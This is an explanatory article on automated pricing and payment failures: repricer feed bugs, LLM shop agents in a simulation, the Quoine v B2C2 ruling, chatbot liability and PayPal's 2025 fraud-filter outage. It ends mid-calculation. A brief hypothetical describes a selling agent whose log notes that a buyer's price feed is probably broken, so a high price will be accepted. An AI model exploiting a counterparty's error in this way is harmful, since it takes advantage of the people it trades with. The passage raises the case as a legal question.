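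### What a floor cannot catch

A price floor does not prevent prices that are too high. If the feed returns £50.01 and the agent charges £50, sales may stop, with no surge of orders to alert anyone to the error. The shop would then lose £280 of profit an hour.

Pan and colleagues measured this trade-off by testing fixed pricing policies in a simulated marketplace, with each shop starting with $80,000. A shop that kept an extreme markup averaged 48 orders and finished with $93,806. One that priced close to its purchase cost received 573 orders but finished with $35,697. A shop that took account of its full costs, competitors' prices and its own sales finished with $144,069. A maximum price would prevent the worst overpricing, but it has to be high enough to allow genuine price rises.

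A floor also depends on an accurate cost figure. Suppose the shop's software sets the floor at cost plus £1. If a faulty record lists the cost as £8 instead of £18, the floor drops from £19 to £9 and the software accepts the £12.30 price.

A small pricing error can cost more than a large one if it lasts longer. If the shop sells 400 of the item a day at £24.50 instead of £25, it loses £200 a day. Over 90 days it loses £18,000, more than three times the loss from the three-hour incident, and the price never comes near the floor.

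Amazon sellers have repeatedly encountered this kind of error. Pricing tools usually compare total prices, including delivery. If the data feed wrongly adds a £4.49 delivery charge to a seller's own listing, the tool cuts the item's price by £4.49 to keep the total the same. The customer never pays the delivery charge, so the seller receives £4.49 less. In the invented example, the price would fall from £25 to £20.51, staying above the £19 floor but removing almost two thirds of the profit.

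Some years after the 2014 incident, Seller_0KUBbLWjYxgEf started a forum thread about such a fault, *Amazon price bug my fba items selling for 70% cheaper*. Other sellers in the thread traced their losses to false delivery charges of £4.49 or £2.99 in Amazon's data. In *Fba items having postage charges added to price*, another seller reported more than 300 sales of £6 items at 67p, with an expected loss of £2 to £3 each, which would total between £600 and £900. These are sellers' own accounts, but users of several pricing tools described the same pattern, which suggests that the fault was in the shared feed.

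One of them responded by adding £4.49 to all their minimum prices. This suggests their tool compared the minimum with the total, including the false delivery charge. With a £19 minimum, that check would allow an item price of £14.51, well below the £18 cost.

Some of these errors are intermittent or last a long time. A reader of ChannelX (2019) reported that for weeks the feed was wrong for random items, so the tool priced each one £5.99 too low for about 20 minutes before correcting it. Seller_CbzxItCXdYU8k, in *Added shipping fee on items sold outside of the UK*, found that a false fee of 3.99 made the tool set a price of 21 in response to a rival's offer of 24.99. Unlike a 1p listing, a price of 21 looks normal to customers and to the seller.

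### When a language model sets the price

Language models can now write the pricing rules themselves. In Business Arena, Pan and colleagues gave 15 models a simulated shop to run for 30 days, with more than 60 tools for tasks such as buying stock, setting prices and answering customers. Each model ran the shop ten times. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned $80,000 into an average of $188,488, but 51% of all runs lost money.

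Gemini wrote its own repricing program. For each destination country, the program added up the supplier's price, freight and tariffs, then undercut visible competitors only if the sale would still leave a margin of at least 15%. If the margin is a share of the selling price, the floor is

minimum price = landed cost / (1 − 0.15)

For an item with a landed cost of £18, that gives £21.18. Gemini averaged a 52% margin on its orders, the highest of any model, and sold about two thirds of its stock.

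But this floor is part of the pricing program, just as the ignored minimum was part of RepricerExpress. If the program underestimates the landed cost, both the price and the floor drop. For example, if £8 of the £18 is freight and tariffs and the program leaves them out, the floor falls to £11.76, and a price of £12.30 passes.

MiniMax M2.5, the weakest model in the test, made this mistake. Its program left shipping and tariffs out of the price floor and charged the same price in every country. After a sudden rise in tariffs, it resumed sales to the affected country without looking up the new rate, and lost $34.15 on the order that Pan and colleagues traced. In one run, it sold 98 of 142 orders below landed cost. Gemini 3.5 Flash looked up the new tariff, paused its US sales and later resumed them on terms that made the buyer responsible for tariffs. It earned $2,136.48 on its traced order.

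Better models also get costs wrong. In a single run, Gemini 3.5 Flash earned a 31.5% margin on one product and lost 37% on another because it underestimated delivery costs. Pan and colleagues tested business judgement without injecting faults into the tools, so these results show how agents misuse cost data rather than how they respond to a broken feed.

*LLP* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from a live pricing system of the same name on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. When someone lists a used phone, the system retrieves 50 similar listings from the previous 90 days, and a small language model suggests a price based on them.

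In an offline test with an untrained version of the model, adding the retrieved listings raised the share of suggestions within 20% of the seller's own price from 17.4% to 49.2%. Training the model as well raised it to 54.6%. In a ten-day live trial, 72% of LLP's suggestions were within 20% of the price the seller finally chose, compared with 40% for the older system.

The researchers also sorted a collection of failures from the live service by hand:

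| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Seller wanted a higher or lower price than the market | 40% |
| Seller's description lacked key details | 20% |
| Poor retrieval | 20% |
| Model misread the listings or invented something | 20% |

Poor retrieval, where the search found no relevant listings or found similar ones with widely varying prices, caused about a fifth of the failures. If "failure" means a suggestion more than 20% away from the seller's price, then 28% of suggestions in the trial were failures, and about 6% of all suggestions failed because of poor retrieval. This is a rough estimate, because Wang and colleagues don't define failure that precisely. The largest group of failures arguably contains no pricing errors, because a seller in a hurry may reasonably ask for less than the market price.

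LLP withholds a suggestion when the model is too uncertain about the digits of the price. With this filter, it suggested prices for 70% of mobile phone products, and 78% of those suggestions were accurate. The filter works well when retrieval returns nothing, as with a phone that isn't on sale yet, because the model becomes very uncertain. It is less likely to help if the search returns 50 consistent listings for the wrong phone. Similarly, false order records in the retail service experiment sometimes made the model more certain of its next action.

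LLP also only suggests prices. Sellers in the live trial could edit or reject the suggested price, and 17% submitted it unchanged. This means a person can notice a bad price before it goes live. An agent that reprices a shop's whole catalogue has no such human review unless the shop adds it.

### Catching a wrong price early

A limit on the size of each change is the simplest addition to a price floor. If the shop blocks any cut of more than 20%, it blocks the drop from £25 to £12.30, a cut of 51%. The limit needs a fixed reference point, such as the previous day's price. If each cut is measured only from the latest price, two cuts of 20% take the item from £25 to £20 and then to £16, which is below cost. Even a well-designed limit would allow the false delivery charge, which cuts the price by only 18%.

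Comparing the data with a second source can catch that smaller error. After its 2018 incident, Informed added a check that compares the marketplace's data about an offer with its own stored record of the listing. The check runs just before a price goes out, and the software discards any price that fails and reports it to the engineers. A shop that has never set a delivery charge could use the same method to reject a feed that shows one. RepricerExpress still had the prices its customers had originally imported, since it later restored them, and a comparison with those would have exposed a 1p price at once. For a competitor's price, the second source could be the competitor's live page.

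Releasing a change to a few items or users first limits the damage if the change is faulty. Informed was introducing its faulty change gradually, so most of the affected users were affected for only part of the incident. But gradual release doesn't detect faults. Informed made the change on 3 April and learned of the problem from customers on 5 April. Two patches that day failed to fix it, and prices kept falling over the weekend. Engineers found the cause on 9 April and finished correcting the prices the next evening.

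Pausing all price changes on 5 April would have prevented most of this, and Informed said afterwards that it would let support staff request a pause during an investigation. The company had already stopped sending price changes for affected items in 2017, when it received false delivery charges from Amazon, according to Pingoru's *Incident involving incorrect shipping prices* (2017). A circuit breaker can trigger such a pause automatically.

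An alarm on sales volume works even if every price check has failed, because it tracks how many units customers buy. Suppose the shop in the example pauses a listing once 120 units sell within an hour, three times the normal rate. At £12.30 the item sells 300 an hour, so the alarm goes off after 24 minutes and the shop loses £684 instead of £5,130. If the alarm only sends a message and someone takes an hour to respond, another 300 units sell and the loss reaches £2,394.

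The same alarm can also detect overpricing if it is triggered when sales stop, but only for popular items. If an item normally sells 40 an hour at random times, the chance of no sales in 15 minutes is about 1 in 22,000, so a gap that long is a strong warning. An item that sells once a day on average has a 37% chance of no sales on a given day, and a shop could overprice it for a week before the gap looked unusual.

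Even when an alarm catches a pricing error quickly, orders can still ship automatically. In *URGENT*, a thread on Amazon's forum, a seller said bots had exploited a pricing error that lasted one minute. The seller said an account manager had promised to cancel the orders, but shipment confirmations arrived anyway. Another seller thought the price had probably been live for longer, because changes take time to appear on Amazon. In either case, pausing the listing would have stopped new orders but not those already on their way to the warehouse. The alarm should therefore also hold unshipped orders, which is easier to arrange when sellers pack their own goods than when Amazon ships them.

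## A lost price feed, a default price and a court ruling: Quoine v B2C2

The public record doesn't explain why RepricerExpress sent out 1p prices. A 2017 pricing failure at a cryptocurrency exchange is much better documented, because it ended in court and both sides had to explain their code. The main accounts are the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019) and the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

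Quoine ran the exchange, and B2C2 traded on it. Their programs followed fixed rules and did not use a language model. The programs sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market price. At the values in B2C2's software, the buyers paid about $3.7 million for $15,000 worth of ether.

### Six days without a price feed

Quoine was also the exchange's main market maker, a trader that keeps buy and sell offers open so that others can always trade. Its quoting program read prices from four other exchanges and placed orders based on them. Quoine's technology chief estimated that the company made around 98% of the exchange's market-making trades.

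On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but forgot to make the matching changes to the quoting program. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Someone had disabled the alert it would normally have raised. The exchange's remaining orders ran out over the next six days.

The shortage of orders then misled a second program. Quoine lent ether to some customers, and a monitor checked whether they could still repay it:

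profit or loss = ether borrowed × (opening price − closing price)

The closing price is what the customer would pay to buy the ether back from sellers on the exchange. Suppose a customer borrowed 100 ether and sold it at 0.04 bitcoin each. If sellers offer 100 ether at 0.04, the loss is zero. If they offer only 20 at that price and the next 80 cost 1 bitcoin each, the average closing price is 0.808 and the monitor calculates a loss of 76.8 bitcoin, even though the price on every other exchange is still 0.04.

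Late on 19 April, the monitor found that two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, no longer had enough collateral. The exchange automatically began buying ether for them at the best price available, however high. Pulsar's purchases started at 11.31pm and used up Quoine's old offers, the last at 0.04233 bitcoin, and then other traders' offers at 0.05 to 1 bitcoin. At 11.52pm, B2C2's program offered ether at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin, and the exchange bought it.

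Pulsar had about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange debited more than 3,000. The exchange didn't check whether a customer could pay for a forced purchase, which Quoine's technology chief admitted was poor design. The trial judge noted that the exchange would have traded only the 13.5 bitcoin if it had made that check. The check would have limited the damage regardless of what caused the bad price, as would a price floor.

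### How a placeholder became a price

B2C2's program set its prices by reading the 20 best offers on the exchange and ignoring the very small ones. If too few remained, the calculation would crash. To prevent this, B2C2's co-founder Maxime Boonen, who wrote almost all of the program, added placeholder prices to its internal copy of the offers. He set them at 10 bitcoin for selling an ether and 0.00001 bitcoin for buying one.

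The placeholders kept the calculation running, but the program didn't mark the resulting prices as different from those based on real offers, and sent them to the exchange as ordinary orders. It had apparently done so regularly before, without consequence, because other traders were always offering better prices.

The placeholder was also a price at which B2C2 was willing to trade. Boonen had first set it close to infinity, then lowered it to the equivalent of 50 bitcoin. In June 2016 he lowered it again to 10, partly so that the exchange wouldn't reject the order. He told the court that he wanted a price B2C2 "would not regret" if someone accepted it.

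B2C2's program limited the size of each sale, but it measured size using an internal value of $50 per ether and ignored the price in the order. It also had an internal value of $1,200 per bitcoin. Together, these values implied a price of about 0.042 bitcoin per ether, close to the market price, so the program already had the numbers needed to reject a price of 10 bitcoin as 240 times too high. B2C2 had little reason to add such a check, since a high selling price could only benefit it, but a shop whose pricing tool falls back on 1p has a strong reason to add one because it could otherwise sell at a loss.

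### What to do when the price is missing

The program could have refused to quote, but Boonen had avoided this because the software was meant to run unattended. If B2C2 had refused that night, Pulsar's forced purchase would probably have stopped after the 1-bitcoin offers, and Quoine would have had to recover the rest of its loan some other way. But refusing can also do harm. When Quoine's quoting program lost its data, it stopped quoting for six days, which emptied the market that the loan monitor relied on. A program that stops quoting must alert someone, and any program that depends on its prices needs to detect that they have stopped.

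Another option is to reuse the last known price for a limited time. At 0.04233 bitcoin, B2C2's 309 ether would have sold for about 13.1 bitcoin. The danger is that the market has moved since. If prices move at random, with a typical daily change of σ, the typical change after t days is σ√t. A trader who earns a margin m on each sale can use an old price until the typical change equals the margin, which gives an age limit of

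t = (m/σ)²

With an invented margin of 0.5% and a typical daily change of 5%, the age limit for a price is 0.01 days, or about 14 minutes. B2C2's orders arrived 21 minutes after the forced buying began, so the last normal price might already have been too old. A shop can usually allow much longer, and could leave a kettle at $43 for a day while someone repairs the price feed.

Handing the decision to a person works only if someone is there to make it. B2C2's two founders watched trades from 8am to 6pm, Greenwich time, and the orders went out almost six hours after the founders had stopped watching. If the decision had waited for them, B2C2 would have issued no quotes until morning.

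B2C2 was trading on 15 exchanges, so its program could also have taken a price from one of the others. If that failed, it could have used a recent price, and if it had neither, it could have stopped and raised an alert.

### Whether Quoine could cancel the trades

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, after B2C2's program had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. B2C2 sued for breach of contract. The Singapore Court of Appeal found no right to cancel in Quoine's terms, for these reasons:

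1. Each trade was a contract between B2C2 and one of the two customers. Quoine only provided the exchange.
2. Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible", and this bound Quoine as well as its users.
3. A risk notice on Quoine's website did mention cancelling trades made at an "aberrant value". But Quoine had uploaded the notice without telling users that it changed their contract, so it didn't.
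4. The court couldn't imply an unwritten right to cancel, because that would contradict the written term.

The majority added that the risk notice wouldn't have helped Quoine anyway, because it covered prices that the system had miscalculated, and B2C2's program had sent the price it was written to send.

Quoine also tried to show that stock exchanges and rivals such as Coinbase and Kraken cancel clearly erroneous trades. The trial judge replied that those exchanges have a written term allowing them to do so. An exchange can therefore avoid Quoine's position fairly easily by including such a term and telling its users about it.

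### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine's remaining argument was that the trades had never been binding because the buyers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. If the other side didn't know but should have, a court can set the contract aside, provided that side also acted unconscionably. Both rules depend on what someone knew, but no human on either side knew about these trades until they were over.

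Four of the five judges focused on what the programmer, Boonen, knew, because a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input, does only what its programmer wrote. They considered the period from when he wrote the code until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept a price of 10 bitcoin, and whether he was trying to exploit that.

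The majority concluded that Boonen, when he wrote the program, didn't know that only a mistaken buyer would accept the default price and wasn't trying to exploit such a mistake. He had set the price mainly to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions and had never considered forced purchases by borrowers. He also didn't know that Quoine's quoting program had failed. The majority agreed with the trial judge that his programming was opportunistic but not sinister. They also held that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

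The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. The answer seemed obvious to him, because Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

Mance objected that the majority's test is almost impossible to meet, because Boonen would have had to foresee this particular failure or believe that every sale at 10 bitcoin must be a mistake. Mance also did not think that Quoine's carelessness decided the case, since the same failure could have happened without it, for example if a mouse had chewed through the cable that carried the price data. If B2C2 had resold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer, a court could take that into account and refuse to undo the trade.

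The majority thought Mance's test was artificial. Both sides had chosen to trade through programs without reserving a right to review the results, and the majority saw no basis for a court to add that right afterwards. The ruling protects traders who resell within minutes and need to know that their purchases are final.

But the majority's rule also creates an awkward incentive, since a programmer who gives little thought to who might accept a default price is safer than one who thinks it through. The "should have known" rule and the court's treatment of deliberate blindness as knowledge limit this somewhat. Mance's approach seems fairer when a price is 250 times too high and the seller recognises the error at once. It would be harder to apply to a price 30% too high, where reasonable traders might disagree.

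The Singapore Court of Appeal found against Quoine on the contract claim but rejected B2C2's claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust. The trial judge had declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin because its price had risen so much since the trades. He left the amount of damages for a later hearing.

### Why the ruling may not fit a language model

Boonen had typed the 10-bitcoin price into the code, so the majority could ask him why he chose it. But nobody types in the prices a language model sets. Its maker trains it on large amounts of text and examples, and the business using it adds instructions such as "stay one dollar below the main competitor".

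The court's definition of a deterministic program doesn't quite capture this difference. If an operator turns off most of the randomness in a language model's output, the model will give nearly the same answer each time, but nobody will have written that answer. The majority's reasoning depends on a person having written the program's decisions, as well as on the program being repeatable.

Suppose a shop's agent loses its price feed and offers a $43 kettle for $4,300, and a customer's buying agent accepts. The model's maker knows nothing about the kettle, and the shop's owner never imagined such a price. A court that considered only their knowledge would find that neither knew of the buyer's mistake, and would let the sale stand. The majority's test also counts the knowledge of anyone who learns of a problem while the program is running, but agents are meant to run without supervision, so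 there may be no such person.

An agent may also write out its reasoning, leaving evidence that B2C2's program could not. Its log might contain the sentence "the buyer's price feed is probably broken, so a high price will be accepted", and a court would have to decide whether that counts as the shop's knowledge. Such a log is plausible, since Yang and colleagues found that a conflict was usually mentioned in two models' reasoning, but they still gave the wrong result.

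Neither judgment settles these questions. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for computers that could be said to have "a mind of their own". Mance's test would need less adapting, because it depends on how the trade would look to a reasonable trader and doesn't require anyone to have programmed the decision.

### Air Canada's chatbot

When an automated system misinforms a customer, the business that runs it may have to pay. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death, and Air Canada's chatbot said that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to the airline's bereavement travel page, which the chatbot linked to, customers could not apply after travelling,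 and Air Canada refused the refund.

The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48. The tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

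The argument for making the business pay is that it chooses the system and can test and correct it, while the customer sees only the answer. Air Canada's staff admitted the chatbot's words were misleading only after Moffatt sent them a screenshot. The argument against is that a business can't prevent every error and might withdraw a useful service if each one led to a claim. The tribunal's rule partly addresses this concern by requiring only reasonable care and protecting only customers who reasonably rely on the answer.

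The Moffatt decision supports only limited conclusions. The legal academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as a low-level ruling with rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) treats it as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. The airline also relied on its contract terms without producing them, and a company that produced a clear term might do better.

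### Target's terms for shopping agents

The American retailer Target puts more of the risk on the customer. Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026), updated on 22 March, cover AI agents that Target has approved and the customer has allowed to use their account. Purchases by such an agent are "considered transactions authorized by you". The customer must review what the agent does and promptly report anything outside its permissions.

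Futurism's *Damaged Goods* objected that customers would pay for the agent's mistakes, such as buying the wrong item or a much more expensive version of the right one. That is mostly right, but a Target spokesperson said the usual return policy still applies, according to Thubron's *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*. A customer who gets the wrong kettle can therefore return it, though this takes time and the policy may exclude some goods.

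The terms are also less clear than the coverage suggests. Under one passage, an agent's actions are authorised when they fall within the permissions the customer approved. Another passage covers purchases by an authorised agent without repeating that limit. In a dispute, Target promises to consider the permissions in force at the time, the evidence of authorisation and the applicable law. A customer who set a $50 limit would have a good argument for a refund if the agent spent $500.

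eMarketer's *Target limits liability as AI shopping assistants gain traction* considers the policy wise, since the retailer can't guarantee how an agent will behave. The agent belongs to another company, and the customer decides what it may do and can revoke its access. Without some rule of this kind, a shopper who regretted a purchase could blame the agent.

However, the customer can't inspect the agent, and checking every order removes much of the benefit of using one. Target chooses which agents to approve and earns money from their purchases. The policy is hardest to defend when the retailer causes the error. Suppose Target's product data lists a two-kettle pack as a single kettle and the agent orders it. The agent acted within its permissions, so the terms appear to treat the order as authorised. Under the reasoning in Moffatt, the retailer would be responsible for the false information,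 though courts elsewhere wouldn't have to follow a British Columbia tribunal's decision.

The payments industry hasn't settled who should pay for an agent's mistakes either. Mastercard asks whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the customer should pay to return an agent's wrong purchase, and says it is developing standards with partners. It has an interest in the answer because it sells a service that ties each agent to a particular user. That link would help prove who authorised the agent, but it wouldn't determine who pays when the agent makes a mistake.

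### Guaranteeing the loss in advance

A third approach is to arrange compensation before the agent starts work. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for holding payments, making claims and reimbursing users. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune that the paper was written by researchers from Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two companies.

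For work such as writing a report, a third party holds the agent's fee and releases it only after checking that the work is done. This isn't enough when the agent handles the user's money, because the money can be lost before anyone checks the work. In these cases, the company providing the agent has to deposit collateral. An underwriter can also charge a premium and promise to repay the user if the agent fails.

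Lichtenberg introduces the problem with an agent that loses $10,000 it was supposed to convert into Canadian dollars. Lichtenberg's claim that nobody currently has to repay the user is too strong, since Air Canada had to pay Moffatt, but Moffatt waited more than a year for the money and had to prove carelessness. Under a guarantee, the user could be paid without a dispute about fault or what a programmer knew, provided the two sides had clearly defined failure. Defining failure is easy for a currency conversion but much harder for an instruction to buy a good kettle.

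The researchers say pricing the risk will be the main difficulty, and they have so far tested the standard only in simulation. If an underwriter covers $10,000 jobs and expects one in 2,000 to lose the full amount, its expected loss is $5 a job, so it charges $6. If the true rate is one in 500, the expected loss is $20 and the underwriter loses an average of $14 a job.

The amount covered matters too. A guarantee limited to Pulsar's deposit would have covered less than half a percent of what Quoine's exchange debited.

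Shared tools make the risk even harder to insure. If the underwriter covers 1,000 of the $10,000 jobs a day and they fail independently, it can expect to pay about $5,000 a day, and a day with losses above $50,000 would be extremely rare. Suppose instead that all the agents use one price feed, which works perfectly except on one day in 2,000, when every job fails. The average loss is still $5,000 a day, but about once every five and a half years the underwriter owes $10 million at once. To set a premium or a reserve, it would need to know which tools its customers' agents share.

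## When fraud checks fail or arrive late: PayPal and German banks, August 2025

A payment company may send every payment through the same fraud check, so one fault can leave all of them unprotected. This apparently happened at PayPal in August 2025. Direct debits that PayPal had not screened reached German banks, and the banks blocked PayPal payments on a large scale. Accounts of the incident describe ordinary payment software and no AI agent, so they show how a broken check disrupts payments but not how an agent reacts to one.

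### How a payment gets its score

Before a bank releases a payment, its software usually makes a read call that sends the details to a fraud-scoring program. The program returns a score based on facts such as the amount, the payee, the customer's device and the account's usual activity. In the simplest version, the score is an estimated probability that the payment is fraudulent. The bank's software releases payments with low scores, refuses those with very high ones and holds the rest for staff to review.

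The right limit depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a fraud costs the bank L, holding a genuine payment costs c, and the score is p. If holding a payment always stops the fraud, the bank should hold it when

p × L > (1 − p) × c

If a fraud costs £900 and a needless hold costs £2, holding a payment loses less money on average than releasing it whenever the probability of fraud is above 0.22%, or about 1 in 450. A bank can therefore sensibly hold a payment that is 99% likely to be genuine.

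### Why the score has a deadline

EU rules require banks to deliver an instant euro transfer within ten seconds, and the fraud check gets only part of that time. Companies submit direct debits in batches, which leaves more time for the check, but each batch still has to reach the bank before a cut-off.

If the score misses its deadline, the software has to act without it. If it releases the payment, a late score can't prevent fraud, but it can prompt the bank to ask for the money back or a shop to stop an order before dispatch. If it holds the payment, the late score ends the delay. The most dangerous design replaces the missing score with a default number. A default of zero makes an unchecked payment look as safe as possible, much as B2C2's placeholder looked like a real price.

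Late scores tend to come in bunches. Suppose a service can score 100 payments a second, in order of arrival, and 120 a second start coming in. The queue grows by 20 a second, so after ten seconds it holds 200 payments and a new arrival waits two seconds. If the deadline is two seconds, every score from then on is late, even though the service is running at full speed and each score is correct. After five minutes, 6,000 payments are waiting. If the service instead discarded requests that had already missed their deadline, it could score about 100 of every 120 payments in time.

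### The weekend of 22 to 25 August

PayPal often collects the money for online purchases by direct debit, which means it requests the money from the customer's bank. A filter at PayPal normally removes suspicious debits first. According to heise online's *Paypal*, the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that this filter had failed "completely or for the most part" at the end of the previous week. PayPal then apparently passed on all its direct debits unchecked.

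*Zahlungsdienstleister-Störung* (2026), an analysis by KPMG's German arm, gives more detail. It doesn't name PayPal, but the date, amounts and events match. According to KPMG, the filters were off for roughly 60 hours, from Friday evening to Monday morning, and let through single debits of several hundred million euros. The failed software included a module that looks for debits without a valid mandate, the customer's permission to collect money. KPMG cites no sources for these details, and it has some interest in making the failure look dramatic because it sells reviews of fraud controls.

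PayPal at first mentioned only a temporary service interruption, and told heise online that the problem was technical and not related to security. About a week later, it blamed a "human programming error" in an update, according to heise online's *Paypal disruptions*. In that explanation, PayPal did not say what the update changed. Months afterwards, KPMG wrote that nothing so far pointed to human error in the validation process, but PayPal is in a better position to know.

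On Monday 25 August, banks flagged millions of suspicious debits and halted PayPal payments, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Recorder, *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*. (The Paypers' *German banks halt EUR 10 billion in PayPal transactions over fraud* (2025) gives 27 August, but that was the day the newspaper story appeared.) Bayerische Landesbank, Hessische Landesbank (Helaba) and DZ Bank blocked all PayPal payments. Other banks may have done less, since the Association of German Banks told reporters that its members had responded in various ways, according to Meyer in The Register.

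Part of the delay came from the weekend. KPMG notes that many banks' monitoring systems run in batches on working days, and that staff mostly don't review alerts on weekends. It adds that the full extent became visible only on Monday evening. Some banks must therefore have blocked PayPal before they knew how large the problem was.

Another problem was that the banks' systems check for odd behaviour by individual customers, such as an unusual amount, and nobody had set them up to detect one large company sending faulty debits in bulk. KPMG lists three missing rules: one for sudden jumps in volume from a single sender, one for runs of payments with inconsistent mandates or data, and one for implausibly large debits from ordinary customers' accounts. The last rule is hardly more than a size limit, and it would have caught a €300 million debit on Friday night if the software had been able to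 hold payments without staff.

### What the €10 billion measures

| Figure | Origin | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| More than €10 billion | Süddeutsche Zeitung, sources unnamed | Payments that banks blocked |
| Hundreds of millions to billions of euros | Banking source, speaking to Reuters | Payments that banks blocked |
| More than €10 billion | KPMG | Unscreened debits that reached German banks |
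| "Certain transactions" | PayPal | Payments affected by a temporary interruption |

KPMG's figure may not be independent of the newspaper's, because it is the same number applied to something slightly different. The banking source's range is consistent with the newspaper's total but too wide to confirm it.

Ordinary shopping can't easily explain €10 billion. PayPal's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) gives a worldwide payment volume of $458 billion for the quarter, or about $5 billion a day. Reuters converted the €10 billion to $11.7 billion, more than two days of that volume. PayPal also said the trouble affected fewer than 5% of its roughly 30 million German users, or at most 1.5 million people. Divided among that many people, €10 billion is about €6,700 each.

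The giant debits that KPMG describes could explain the difference. Twenty false debits of €300 million each would add €6 billion to the total, and no shopper's account could have paid any of them. Repeated submissions of the same debit could also have inflated the total. Both explanations are guesses, but they are a reason not to treat the total as a measure of fraud or trade.

A blocked payment isn't a loss, because the block either stopped a false debit or delayed a genuine one.

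### Failing open and failing closed

A system *fails open* if it lets transactions through when a check is unavailable, and *fails closed* if it holds them. PayPal's software failed open, because it kept sending debits after the filter stopped working. The banks then in effect failed closed, stopping debits because they could no longer rely on PayPal's checks, even though their own were still running. Most of the debits they stopped may well have been genuine.

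A system can fail open without anyone choosing that behavior. If a program's rule is "stop the debit if the filter reports a problem", an update that disconnects the filter lets every debit through, because no problems get reported. If the rule is "send the debit only if the filter has approved it", the same fault stops every debit, and someone notices within the hour. PayPal hasn't explained its fault in enough detail to show whether its software followed the first rule, but debits went out unfiltered, as they would have under that rule.

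Stol.it's *Panne bei PayPal* reported that the banks' block mostly hurt merchants, whose money arrived late. Savings bank customers noticed the disruption for some hours on Monday. A PayPal transaction through one savings bank still failed on Tuesday evening, and by Friday the large retailer Otto had suspended PayPal payments, according to heise online's *Paypal payment blocks have a lasting effect*. PayPal accounts for almost 30% of German online sales, so even a short block affects a lot of trade.

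The banks would probably have done better to block only the large direct debits instead of all of them. Direct debits are unusually easy to undo. Under the European scheme's ordinary rules, a customer can demand the money back within eight weeks without giving a reason, and the bank then recovers it from the company that collected it. A wrong debit of €30 is therefore a nuisance, unlike Lobstar Wilde's transfer, which nobody could reverse. But a customer may not notice a false debit for weeks, and one large enough to empty an account can make the rent payment bounce. The banks would have needed a rule for separating out large debits, and according to KPMG, many of them didn't have one.

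### Blocked debits mistaken for empty accounts

The blocks then set off another error at PayPal. A direct debit usually bounces because the customer has too little money, and PayPal's software apparently treated the banks' rejections that way. heise online found that customers' transaction records showed a shortfall in their bank accounts. PayPal said it would try to collect the money again within four working days, plus a bank processing fee. It also showed customers a red warning that their PayPal balance was negative.

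The error propagated because PayPal's software attached the wrong cause to a real rejection and acted on that cause. The second collection also risked charging people twice if the first debit eventually went through. Helaba's staff checked individual payments by hand to avoid double bookings, which made the backlog even slower to clear.

Correcting the balances took longer than repairing the filter. PayPal said by 27 August that it had resolved the issue, but customers were still getting emails about shortfalls the following Tuesday. By then PayPal was telling them they didn't need to do anything and it would review each case itself.

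### What the incident cost

The best evidence of the cost is in PayPal's results for the quarter. The company's chief financial officer, Jamie Miller, said that transaction margin, the revenue left after the direct costs of handling payments, grew 7% excluding interest on customer balances. The August disruption had reduced that growth by 1.5 percentage points, largely because PayPal set aside money for expected transaction losses.

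PayPal forecast a transaction margin of about $15.5 billion for 2025, up 5% to 6%, which implies about $14.7 billion for 2024, or $3.7 billion a quarter. One and a half percent of the quarterly margin is roughly $55 million. The growth figure excludes interest, so the actual base is smaller and $50 million is probably closer. That is less than half a percent of the reported €10 billion.

PayPal also gave affected customers a €10 credit. A second heise online article titled *Paypal disruptions* estimates that these credits cost up to €15 million, some of which PayPal may have included in the expenses Miller described. Neither this estimate nor Miller's figure covers the merchants' delayed income or the hours bank staff spent on the backlog.

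Supervisors were less alarmed than the banks. The German savings banks' association reported a "significant impact on payment transactions" throughout Europe. Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, which supervises PayPal in Europe, told heise online that no major disruption had required it to intervene. BaFin, its German counterpart, said only that it knew of the incident and was in close contact with the institutions. Both regulators made their statements in the first week, when staff were still working through the backlog.

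### An example with 6,000 late scores

PayPal's failure lasted a weekend, but a bank faces the same choice on a smaller scale whenever fraud scores arrive late. Suppose that 12 of the 6,000 payments in the overloaded queue (0.2%) are fraudulent. The check normally catches 90% of frauds, each undetected fraud costs £900, and each genuine payment held costs £2 in staff time and annoyed customers.

If the bank fails open, it loses the frauds that the check would have caught:

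6,000 × 0.002 × 0.9 × £900 = £9,720

If it fails closed and waits for the late scores, it catches those frauds but delays every genuine payment:

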